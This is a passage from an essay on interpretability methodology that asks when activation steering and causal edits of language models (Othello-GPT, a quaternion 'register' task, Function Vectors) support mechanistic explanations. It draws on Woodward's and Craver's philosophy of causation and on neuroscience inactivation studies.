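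Successful steering confirms a description of what a feature does when clamped, but the feature may respond to something broader or narrower than that description. Jørgensen and Hansen's suggestion that steering confirms a feature's "ground truth" label is therefore too strong. They are more cautious about practical uses, and call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage".

Other work also suggests that the usual ways of ranking features are imperfect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several methods that rank features by importance and steer with the top k together. Steering did not improve consistently with any of them as k increased. Beyond some point, features with little or negative effect outweighed the helpful ones.

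### When a feature fails to steer

Whether a steering failure counts against an explanation depends on what the explanation predicted, so the benchmarks alone don't show that most features explain little. For example, amplifying the "primary" feature failed to make the model write about primary things. But if the hypothesis was that the feature marks the current word as "primary", amplifying it should make the model continue as if it had just read that word, and "school" is what we would expect. The steering test scored this output as a failure, but it is fairly good evidence for that hypothesis.

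The same thing happened with features that scored high on both measures. Amplifying a feature for "contact" produced "lenses", and amplifying one for forms of "have" produced "been".

Some features may also have effects that no test of topics would reveal. For example, a feature might influence which earlier word a later attention head attends to, without favouring any particular output. A feature may also fail the test because its label is wrong, the clamping strength is badly chosen, or it needs the other features that usually accompany it. Judges also make mistakes. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, clamping a feature labelled "cavalry" turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and the judge scored it zero on whether it included the concept.

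In AxBench, the features chosen for detection identified their concepts well, with an average detection score of 0.917, but their average steering score was 0.157 out of 2. These results suggest that poor steering is common even among features that respond to the right concept, so a single steering failure is weak evidence about what a feature responds to. It should, however, lower confidence that the feature alone drives the model to write about the concept.

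Ranking explanations by how well they control the model would also give absurd results. Prompting came first in both comparisons, yet an instruction to mention coffee doesn't explain how the model represents coffee. Prompting may be all an engineer needs, but a method that controls the model less well than prompting can still reveal something about the model that prompting can't.

A claim that the model naturally uses a feature would be weakened more if switching the feature off on inputs where it is normally active changed nothing, and checks showed that other features hadn't compensated. Neither benchmark tested this, since both measured whether a feature could introduce a concept where it didn't belong.

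## Edits whose consequences later computation works out

Checking whether a steered model mentions coffee is a weak test of an explanation, because many different changes can make one word more likely. If an activation holds a value that the model uses in later computation, changing that value should also change whatever depends on it, including results that the edit doesn't specify. Similarly, someone who thinks a spreadsheet cell holds an item's price can enter a new number and check whether the tax, discount and total all change by the right amounts. This is a much harder test of the hypothesis than checking whether a single number changes.

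### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

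They suspected that the model kept track of the board, so they trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe with two layers was right 98.3% of the time at the best layer. To find out whether the model used this information, they edited it:

1. Pick one disc and imagine the board B′ with that disc flipped.
2. Adjust the activation x at the last move by gradient descent until the probe reads B′ from it: x ← x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x, where L measures the probe's error and α is the step size.
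3. Let the next layer run, then adjust its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
4. If B′ has N legal moves, take the N moves that the model now rates highest, and count the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed.

The repetition in step 3 matters because the layer after an edit tended to restore the disc's old colour, presumably using information from earlier moves in the game.

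On 1,000 boards that legal play could reach, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got equally good results without gradient descent. They added one direction per square to the residual stream, much as in ordinary steering. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

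### Why a pattern of moves is hard to fake

ROME and DAS both search for a change that produces the desired output. The search in Othello-GPT stops when the *probe's* output matches the new board, and it doesn't use the model's predicted moves. Those moves are therefore a real test of the edit, and the rules of Othello determine which ones are correct.

Those answers are also quite specific. Suppose a row contains an empty square, two white discs and a black disc, in that order, and it is black's turn. Considering this row alone, black can legally play on the empty square. Flipping one disc has a different effect depending on which it is:

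- If the white disc next to the empty square becomes black, the move is illegal, because it no longer traps anything.
- If the other white disc becomes black, the move is still legal, because one white disc remains trapped.
- If the black disc becomes white, the move is illegal, because no black disc closes the line.

The model has to get this right along every line that passes through the edited square. In the benchmark used by Li and colleagues, a flip changed the legality of about two squares on average. If an edit based on a false explanation changed two squares at random out of 20 plausible ones, it would pick the right pair once in 190 tries. If a true explanation would succeed 95% of the time, then by the odds formula given earlier, a success would raise the explanation's probability from 50% to over 99%. The figure of 20 is only illustrative, but making a model answer "Rome" by accident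 is much easier than matching the right pair of squares.

The impossible boards also strengthen the test because no game in the training data led to one, whereas an edit to a possible board might work by pushing the model towards memories of similar games. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, recommend testing a model's causal use of such a representation on activations that no input produces. As noted earlier, unnatural activations can set off hidden pathways. But a hidden pathway that produced the right legal moves for a thousand different impossible boards would itself have to apply the rules of Othello to the edited board, so the main part of the explanation would still be true.

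The edits also bear on the content claim. Millière and Buckner require that a representation be able to misrepresent. An edited Othello-GPT is a clear case, because its moves fit the board that the probe decodes but not the game in progress.

### What the Othello edits leave open

Li and colleagues made edits that worked almost perfectly, even though they were mistaken about how the model encodes the board. Their linear probes for black and white discs had error rates above 20%, so they concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The success of the original edits was good evidence that the model used information about the board, but it couldn't confirm the description of how that information was encoded.

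The directions also don't have to be unique. *MetaOthello*, a study of transformers trained on several versions of Othello's rules, reports that directions from a probe for the classic game could edit boards in another version about as well as that version's own directions, though the two sets were only moderately similar. This is a milder case of the problem with politeness vectors.

The edits also don't explain how the model works out the state of the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues think the model probably combines many local rules instead of following one compact algorithm. One such rule is roughly that if a player has played on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its mistakes.

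A bigger problem for the natural-use claim is that the model doesn't always seem to need the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the model's predictions of legal moves were correct. In the second half of the game, the predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice once few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Yet editing the board in that half still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so a model can evidently respond to an edited board even when it has another way of finding the legal moves.

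The training data also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found that a version trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games didn't have this problem. Someone who only checked whether probes could read the championship model's board might have missed the problem.

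Claims that Othello-GPT *understands* its world go further still. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show a board representation that plays a role in prediction, but argues that calling that representation a world model doesn't establish a broader kind of understanding.

### A hidden sign

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a smaller test in which they knew exactly what the state was and how it should be updated. They fine-tuned language models with about 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one.

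In one version, the states are the quaternions 1, i, j and k, each with a plus or minus sign. The model sees arbitrary letters instead of these symbols. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j, and the order matters, because i·j = k but j·i = −k. Starting from 1, the moves i, j, j give:

1. i·1 = i
2. j·i = −k
3. j·(−k) = −i

If the first two moves had come in the opposite order, the state after them would have been k instead of −k. The symbol therefore depends only on which moves occurred, but the sign also depends on their order. Shih and colleagues call the sign the hidden bit. A second version of the task uses the eight symmetries of a square, which also have a hidden bit but a different rule for updating it.

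The edit acts at the token where the model has just written the sign. Shih and colleagues computed the average activation for each state, μ(s), and added the difference between the state with the opposite sign, s̃, and the actual state, s:

edited activation = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here z is the activation at layer 12, and Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional activation space, which makes this a rank-16 edit. The written text stays the same, so "−k" is still available to the model even though its activation at that token now indicates k. If the activation works as a register, a place where the model stores a value for later use, the model should apply the next move to k.

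The rank-16 edit produced the edited state's successor on 80% of test items with quaternions and 91% with the symmetries of a square. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions perpendicular to the chosen subspace, did so only about 2% of the time. Replacing the whole activation did no better than the rank-16 edit. One dimension was enough for the full effect with quaternions, and two with the symmetries.

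### Supplying a state or supplying an answer

These scores alone don't exclude the possibility that the edit simply pushes the model towards a particular next sign. Shih and colleagues therefore held the edited state fixed and changed the upcoming move. In the example, the correct next states are:

| Next move | From the original state, −k | From the edited state, k |
|---|---|---|
| j | −i | i |
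| i | j | −j |

An edit that only favoured a plus sign would give the right answer for the move j and the wrong one for the move i. In this move-swap control, the model preferred the sign that fitted the actual move by 57 percentage points with quaternions and 68 with the symmetries. There are only two signs, so it chose correctly about 79% and 84% of the time, respectively.

A copied activation might also contain an answer that the model had already prepared in the run it came from. A conflicting-continuation control tested this by copying the activation from a single real run that had reached the edited state but whose next sign differed from the one the current move required. For example, suppose that in the source run the model was at k and the next move was i, leading to −j. In the current run the next move is j, which should lead from k to i, so the correct sign is plus. If the activation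 carried a prepared answer, the model would give minus. The model followed the current move on 80% of quaternion items and 90% of symmetry items, and gave the source run's answer on the rest.

Neither control rules out an edit that reverses the model's next answer without changing the state it worked from. In both groups, flipping the current hidden bit reverses the next one whatever the move is, so such an edit would pass both tests. This is not a very natural alternative explanation, because a fixed push can't turn minus into plus for some moves and plus into minus for others. But a successful edit is much less surprising when the answer is one bit than when it is the pattern of legal moves on an Othello board.

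Shih and colleagues also investigated how the edit took effect. With quaternions, cutting one attention connection in layer 22, from the sign's token to the place where the model computes the next sign, removed 94% of the edit's advantage. With the symmetries, they had to cut four connections to remove 69%. A mechanistic explanation needs this sort of detail about parts and organisation. However, when they cut the quaternion connection without editing anything, the model still gave the right sign about 80% of the time. The connection seems to carry the edited value to where the model uses it, but the unedited model must have another source for most of that information.

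In the main tests, Shih and colleagues supplied the correct written states up to the edit. When the model wrote the states itself, they kept only the runs that were correct up to that point (46% of quaternion runs and 77% of symmetry runs). The edit then redirected the next state in 66% of the remaining quaternion runs and 90% of the remaining symmetry runs. The quaternion result fell just short of the 70% threshold they had set in advance. The final answer usually followed the edited state too, in 72% and 85% of these runs, respectively. This is weaker evidence than the change in the next state, because once the model has written down the altered state, it can read that state from its own text.

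The results replicated in a second model, Mistral-7B, with success rates of 93% and 94%. In both models, versions trained only on final answers and versions with no training on the task performed at about chance after the edit. A probe could read the sign perfectly in all of them, since the sign appears in the text at that token, but only the versions trained to write out each state used it to compute the next one. This makes the register a convincing positive example, but we can infer only a limited amount from it about other models. Fine-tuning taught these models to write each state and continue from it, whereas an ordinary model may never gather the information it needs in one place.

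### Function Vectors

Shih and colleagues then asked whether a popular steering method works in a similar way. A language model can often pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", it will translate the next English word into Spanish. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry information about the task from the examples to the end of the prompt. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task and added the averages together:

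Function Vector = Σ (average output of head h on prompts for the task)

Adding this vector to GPT-J raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 39% to 91% when the prompt's examples had shuffled answers, such as "dog → gato", and from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt had no examples.

The same Function Vector produces a different answer for each word in the prompt, so it can't contain the answers. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, partly because adding it in the late layers has much less effect. In this respect it resembles an Othello edit more than a ROME edit. But later layers may respond to an added vector differently from how they would respond to the model's own record of the task.

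In the quaternion task, a vector built in a similar way from attention heads changed the next state as intended on 64% of items, compared with 80% for the register edit. The attention-head vector was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the median cosine between the two was 0.25. Between 6% and 13% of the attention-head vector's squared length lay in the register's subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that this vector does not write directly into the register.

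Their own figures suggest a less complete separation. The steering vector is 2.19 times as long as the register edit and has a cosine of 0.254 with it, so its component along the edit is 2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56 times the edit's length. That component might account for much of the steering vector's success, just as two very different politeness vectors could share the one part that has an effect. Removing the component and repeating the test would show whether it does.

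### Natural size and equal size

For ordinary language tasks, nobody knows a rule by which the model updates its state, so the same test isn't possible. Shih and colleagues tested a weaker idea, that adding a Function Vector at a layer recreates the activation the model would have had there if the examples had been correct. They chose one effective setting for each of two models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they added a vector after layer 7 for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added one after layer 8 for translating English into Spanish. They tested each on 64 new prompts with shuffled examples.

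They measured how far each edit shifted the model's preference from another answer to the right one. For reference, they copied the activations at the last token from a prompt with correct examples, at the chosen block and every later one. This reference is just a yardstick, since copying the final block's activation essentially hands over the other run's answer. A score of 1 means that an edit did as much on average:

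| Edit at the chosen block | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function Vector at its effective size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function Vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Model's own activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Natural change, enlarged | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function Vector for another task, same size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

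The natural change is the difference between a model's activations on the correct prompt and on the shuffled one. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. These vectors had almost no effect when Shih and colleagues shrank them to the natural length. Copying the model's own activation from the correct prompt also had almost no effect, so the effective vectors can't have worked by recreating that activation.

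The last four rows are equal-size controls, which test whether any push of that length would help. In Llama, only the right Function Vector clearly helped, so its direction mattered a lot. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, and so did the enlarged natural changes. This may be because the shuffled examples mislead the model and several kinds of large push can stop it from following them. A researcher who had tested only the right vector in Qwen could easily have taken its success as evidence that it represented the past tense.

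### How unnatural the vectors are

The figures of 77 and 26 partly reflect the large multipliers Shih and colleagues used. They multiplied the vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs unscaled. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), another study of such vectors, used multipliers between 0.5 and 5. The lengths Shih and colleagues report appear to include the multipliers. If so, an unscaled Function Vector would still have been about 5 times as long as the natural change at these blocks in Qwen, and 2.6 times as long in Llama.

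The choice of block matters more. Shih and colleagues built the Qwen vector from heads in layers 16 to 18 and added it after block 7. For Llama, they used a head in layer 13 and added its output after block 8. At those points, the model's own heads have not yet moved task information to the last token. The copied activation may therefore contain little of it, which would also explain why the natural change was so small. And because the edit leaves the shuffled examples in place, later heads will still read the wrong task from them.

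The failure of the copied activation is therefore much less surprising than it first looks. It still weakens the case for treating successful steering at block 7 as evidence that the model stores the task there, but it doesn't count against the idea that a Function Vector resembles something the model uses at layers 16 to 18. Copying activations and rescaling the vector at those layers would test that idea more fairly.

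In one of two further experiments on what the vectors do, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. In all 14 cases they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at block 22 or later in Qwen and block 18 or later in Llama. If the vector had quickly set off a lasting change in the model's state, the effect should have survived earlier subtraction. The effect therefore seems to depend on the vector staying present through most of the model's layers.

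In the other experiment, they gave the possible answers arbitrary labels and then swapped them. A vector that stood for "the correct answer" should have pushed towards whichever label was now correct. The part of the effect that followed the correct answer was slightly negative in both models, and another part stayed with the same label after the swap. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels 93% of the time and Llama 70%, so the models could mostly do the task.

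Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there. Model, task, layer and strength changed together, so the contrast between Llama and Qwen may not reflect a general difference between the models. A representation of the task could also be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case copying one activation would fail even though the model was using the representation.

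### Looking for states that nobody has defined

It is easiest to test an edit by its downstream consequences when researchers already know the state and how it should change. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to do without that knowledge in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They let a model process some text before choosing what it has to do next, then compare hidden states by how the model responds to each possible continuation. Two states that give the same answer now may still lead to different answers later. In a blind test on 16 networks with known designs, the method identified the right kind of internal organisation in 14. The result holds only for the kinds of organisation, edits and continuations they considered.

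*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests this idea on short stories in which objects change places. The experimenters copied the model's state after one story into its run on another, then asked where each object was. When an object's location differed between the stories, the model gave the location from the first story in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. When the experimenters copied everything the model had stored about the first story, the figure rose to between 65% and 92%. The smaller edit therefore seems to have copied only part of what the model uses. Even where that edit had changed immediate answers, a model allowed to reason first could reread the story it had been given.

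## What philosophers of causal explanation ask beyond control

Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT and rewriting a fact with ROME both control a model's output, but the Othello edit is much better evidence for the explanation behind it. Philosophers of science were working out why such cases differ long before anyone steered a language model, mostly with examples from biology and neuroscience. Interventionists, above all James Woodward, study which causal relationships are useful for explanation, and mechanists such as Carl Craver study what makes something a working part of a mechanism.

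### Reaching the effect by one route only

Woodward's minimal account requires only that some intervention on X would change Y. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he also set out what counts as an intervention. Roughly, an act is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

- it changes X;
- while it lasts, it alone determines X, so X's usual causes make no difference;
- it affects Y only through X;
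- it isn't correlated with any other cause of Y that bypasses X.

When a doctor gives patients a useless drug and this cheers them up, the doctor affects their recovery through their mood rather than through the drug. An experimenter who sets a barometer's dial to match the air pressure breaks the rule that an intervention must not be correlated with other causes of the outcome, because air pressure affects the weather.

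Clamping a feature gives the researcher sole control of its value, whereas after adding a steering vector, the activation along that direction still depends partly on the prompt. The difference matters little, because both cases fit Geiger and colleagues' broader notion of an intervention as a rule that turns a variable's old mechanism into a new one.

How we define X matters much more. If X is the activation's component along a chosen direction, experiments on networks meet these conditions about as well as any experiment could, because the researcher changes that number and nothing else at that point. If X is politeness and the vector also contains some formality, the same change is not a proper intervention on X, because it also affects the output through formality.

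Woodward's conditions thus help assess the influence claim, and also the content claim once a researcher names the part after what it supposedly represents. They don't help assess claims about location or natural use. The passenger's test of the handbrake meets all of these conditions, provided the driver doesn't take a foot off the accelerator at the same time.

### Stability, specificity and proportionality

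Some causal relationships explain more than others. In *Causation in Biology* (2010), Woodward described three ways they differ. Falling short in one of them doesn't make a causal claim false, so it doesn't refute the influence claim.

A relationship is stable if it continues to hold when the background changes. In Llama2-7B-chat, steering had the wrong effect on about a third of prompts, so the relationship between steering and behaviour was not very stable. This counts mainly against the content claim, since a direction that stands for a behaviour should have a similar effect in most contexts. Stability across ordinary inputs is also relevant to natural use, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. A handbrake slows a car on almost any road, even though drivers normally use the foot brake.

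Woodward distinguishes two senses of specificity. In one, a cause is specific if its different values produce many different effects. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense because it determines what we hear, while the power switch only affects whether we hear anything. Editing an Othello board is like turning the dial, because flipping different discs makes different moves legal. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature is closer to turning up the volume, because it mainly makes one topic more prominent.

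Fine-grained control supports the content claim if something other than the desired output determines what each setting means. For Othello, the probes and the rules of the game did this. Control is weaker evidence if researchers search for each setting separately, as with ROME, which can write "Paris", "Rome" or "Sweden" into the same matrix only because its search builds a new vector for each answer.

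In the other sense, a cause is specific if it has few other effects. ROME did badly by this standard, since its edits often made GPT-J give wrong answers to other questions about the same subject that it had previously answered correctly. That counts against the claim that the edit changed a representation of one particular fact.

Proportionality is about how much detail to include in the cause. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red and nothing else. If it pecks at a scarlet triangle, "because it was scarlet" is too narrow, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one, and "because it was coloured" is too broad.

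A location claim can be too broad or too narrow. In the quaternion task, editing one dimension had the full effect, so naming the whole activation as the cause would be too broad. In Alpaca-7B, trained edits at many different heads produced truthful answers, so "these 16 heads" is too narrow an answer to where one can steer truthfulness.

### Changing the whole and its parts

A mechanist also needs to know which parts belong to the mechanism. A car's radio is part of the car, but not of the mechanism that moves it. Craver's test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) is mutual manipulability. A part is relevant to what the whole does if some change to the part's activity would change the whole's behaviour, and some change to the whole's behaviour would change the part's activity. Neuroscientists test the first direction by damaging or stimulating a brain area, and the second by giving someone a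 task and recording the area's activity.

Steering experiments test only the effect of the part on the whole. The effect of the whole on the part bears on natural use. Requiring that effect too excludes the handbrake, because the lever stays in the same place whatever the car's speed. It also excludes the dormant unit in the three-unit network discussed earlier, which can change the output but is zero on every input.

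The test doesn't exclude the direction (1, 1, 0) in the same network, because the activation along this direction varies with the input and copying it changes the output. The learned MLP direction in GPT-2 small passes for the same reason. Craver also requires that the thing be a *part* of the system, but Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about whether such a direction counts as a part.

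Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raise a more general objection to mutual manipulability in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness* (2016). They argue that every intervention on a whole mechanism is "fat-handed", meaning that it directly changes several things that affect the outcome. What the whole does consists of what its parts do, so any intervention that changes the whole also directly changes at least one part. Woodward's conditions require the intervention to affect the parts only by way of the whole, so no intervention on the whole can meet them.

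Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich largely accepted this in 2021. They reinterpreted experiments in which someone performs a task as ordinary interventions on the task's *input*. On this account, a relevant part lies causally between the input and the output.

This repair suits neural networks well. To make GPT-2 small answer "John" instead of "Mary", a researcher changes the sentence and can then record every activation on the way to the answer. Geiger and colleagues define the corresponding quantity, the indirect effect through a part Z. If x is the old input and x′ the new one, then

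indirect effect through Z = output(x′) − output(x′, with Z held at its value for x)

If this equals the total effect, output(x′) − output(x), then Z completely mediates the change.

Even complete mediation doesn't establish the location claim. In the three-unit network, changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4. The output stays at 1 if we hold the third unit at its old value, and also if we instead hold the direction (1, 1, 0) at its old value. Each direction therefore completely mediates the change, even though the two are at right angles.

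### A skill that survives losing motor cortex

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on or off within milliseconds. *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress* (Sullivan, 2016) examines a study by Otchy and colleagues (2015) that tested whether such sudden changes reveal what a brain area does.

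The same laboratory had earlier taught thirsty rats to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart, for water. Rats that lost the forelimb area of motor cortex before training couldn't learn the sequence. Rats that lost it after training performed as well as before. Otchy and colleagues then compared three interventions on this area in trained rats:

- They injected a drug that suppressed its activity. Performance dropped markedly, and the rats could no longer make the fine paw movements.
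- They used light to activate its neurons at the first press. Performance dropped at once.
- They removed it and let the rats heal for at least five days. The rats performed as well as before.

The rats could still perform the skill without motor cortex. With only the first two results, most researchers would have concluded that motor cortex carries out the skill, because two quite different methods pointed to it. Relearning is an unlikely explanation, because each rat's distinctive way of pressing the lever returned without any practice.

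Otchy and colleagues found the same pattern in zebra finches. Suppressing a brain area called Nif with a drug disrupted the birds' learned songs, but destroying it did not. They think a sudden change in one area disturbs connected areas, which later adjust. On this view, the influence claim was true but the natural-use claim was false. Woodward's conditions don't exclude such an experiment, because the disturbance affected the movement through the targeted area.

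Later work supports this interpretation for the rats. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced two inputs to the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. After the rats had learned the skill, silencing the input from motor cortex had no effect on performance, but silencing the input from the thalamus disrupted the skill, and the rats went back to pressing the lever in ways typical of their species.

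### Instructive and permissive roles

The songbird result led Otchy and colleagues to distinguish instructive brain areas from permissive ones. An instructive area supplies information that the animal uses in the task. A permissive area doesn't supply such information, but other areas can't work normally without its activity, much as a radio can't play a particular song without electricity.

*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes, in discussing auditory cortex, that some researchers have taken recovery after permanent damage to show that the damaged area was permissive. This assumes that behaviour recovers because the remaining areas regain their balance, but another area might instead have taken over the damaged area's function.

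Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tested that assumption in 13 mice trained to detect faint visual patterns:

1. They silenced primary visual cortex (V1) on about a third of trials. The mice did much worse on those trials.
2. They kept V1 silenced throughout every session for six days. By the first full day, the mice had largely recovered.
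3. They went back to silencing V1 on a third of trials. The deficit returned on the first day.

If V1 were merely permissive and other areas had adjusted to its absence, the mice should have coped in the last stage. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and that mice use it by default, but that other circuits can replace it. Continuous light reduced V1 activity by 76%, so the remaining activity may have helped the mice in the second stage. But mice also recovered substantially when the researchers removed V1 altogether. Recovery therefore does not reliably show that an area had been merely permissive.

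The distinction between permissive and instructive roles still applies to language models, even though a model can't recover over several days, because an ordinary run doesn't change its weights. Suppose a component adds the same vector to the residual stream on every input, and later layers work badly without it. Setting its output to zero would damage the model's answers, although the component carries no information about the input. A researcher who only removed the component might therefore mistake its permissive role for an instructive one. Patching in its output from another run would distinguish the two roles, because the patch would change nothing. The distinction is therefore relevant to both the content and the natural-use claims.

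### Lessons from optogenetics

Sullivan argues that researchers can learn what causes behaviour from optogenetics only to the extent that they know how the technique goes wrong. They can find out by comparing it with older methods whose errors they understand better, and by studying the wider circuit and the animal's behaviour in more detail. The standard is a severe test, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for a test that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. In the odds formula given earlier, a severe test makes P(E if H is false) small.

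In *To Better Twist the Lion's Tail*, Craver lists ten virtues of intervention tools, including selectivity, reversibility and the range of values they can produce. He argues that Woodward's ideal intervention covers only precision. Physiological relevance is a separate virtue, and it helped drive the development of optogenetics largely independently of how surgical the interventions were. No real intervention is perfect on all ten, and improving one can make another worse.

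By these standards, the Golden Gate Claude demonstration was strong on precision but weak on a language model's equivalent of physiological relevance, because Anthropic clamped the feature far above its normal range.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply similar ideas to neural networks. They argue that researchers can't explain how a whole system works by using separate tools for separate questions. They recommend the coordinated strategies used in the life sciences, such as breaking a behaviour into simpler functions, finding the parts responsible, and ruling out rival explanations.

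Their example is a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how early neurons detect simple edges, which later neurons combine into lines and then curves. To test whether the final neurons instead detected particular curved objects, the researchers showed the network artificial curves. The neurons responded regardless of the curves' colour and fill. One of the researchers then used the explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, and it responded to images much like the original circuit.

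Kästner and Crook count this reconstruction as a severe test, and they are probably right, because a badly mistaken explanation would be unlikely to yield a working copy. The reconstruction covers only a small part of an image classifier, about 50,000 parameters. But successful steering provides no comparable test, because someone who knows that adding a vector makes a model polite still couldn't build the part of the model that makes it polite.

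### From influencing an answer to representing something

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, make a philosophical case for intervening on networks. Test scores and probes are not very good at exposing false hypotheses about a network's internal organisation, because a high score may reflect memorised answers and a probe may find information that the model never uses. Interventions can do better, but Millière and Buckner add that the resulting changes should fit the hypothesis and should not be explainable merely as the effect of pushing the network away from its training data. This standard is hard to meet when steering at 15 standard deviations.

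Millière and Buckner take their three conditions for representation (information, influence on behaviour and the possibility of misrepresentation) from a 2023 paper by Jacqueline Harding. Their second condition requires that the activation pattern influence behaviour in a way that bears on the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) instead requires that the system use *the information* that the pattern carries.

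The MLP direction in GPT-2 small satisfies the looser version but not the stricter one, because one part of the direction carried the information and a different part affected the answer. A successful edit by itself supports only the looser version.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate all three conditions with a puzzle from animal psychology. An animal or network sees two pairs of pictures and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm has three steps:

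1. Check whether the first pair matches, and call the result B₁.
2. Check whether the second pair matches, and call the result B₂.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

B₂ carries information about the second pair, and the algorithm uses that information. If someone sets B₂ to "different" when the pictures match, B₂ misrepresents them and the answer will be wrong.

### Why a translation can be too clever

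Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm correctly describes a network. The researcher needs one translation from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and another from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The description is correct if, for every intervention the researcher considers,

translation of the edited network's result = result of the algorithm with the translated edit

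Geiger and colleagues say that steering fits this framework if we translate "add v to the activation" into an intervention on the algorithm. But the algorithm can then be extremely simple, such as a switch that makes the answers polite. Similarly, they say that experiments that erase a concept test whether a model uses the concept but don't show how.

Interchange interventions copy values from real runs, so each variable of the algorithm has to perform its function with the values that real inputs produce. Geiger and colleagues write that without these interventions, the analysis "will fail to uncover how the network reasons", though it may still reveal how to control that reasoning.

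Even this requirement isn't demanding enough if researchers may use any translation they like between network and algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under fairly weak conditions, *every* network that solves a task implements *every* algorithm for it, though the translations can be extremely contrived. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm, and its layers must lose almost no information.

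A small system illustrates the problem. It computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and then computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four pictures. No part of it stores B₂, whether the second pair matches, but comparing D₁ with D₂ reveals it. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. A translation can therefore find B₂. Changing B₂ while leaving the first pair alone means flipping the final answer, D₂, so the edit always succeeds.

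Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that this system really implements the three-step algorithm, because the translation tells us how to manipulate the system. If we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour, they find it hard to see what more we could demand. Someone who disagrees assumes that an explanation must also be right about how the system reaches its answers. The example supports this assumption wherever the natural-use claim is at stake. An edit that overwrites the final answer would succeed whether or not the system had ever compared the second pair, so its success is no evidence that the comparison took place.

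Geiger, Harding and Icard require more of an explanation that must predict new cases. If a child uses the three-step algorithm to solve the puzzle with shapes and faces, we can expect the child to solve it with arrows too, as long as the child can tell whether two arrows match. A contrived translation doesn't justify this kind of prediction. They suggest that restricting translations to linear ones may help, and cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found this way to predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. The restriction also makes it possible for a hypothesis to fail, as two of the four hypotheses about price bounds did in Alpaca.

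### One decomposition or several

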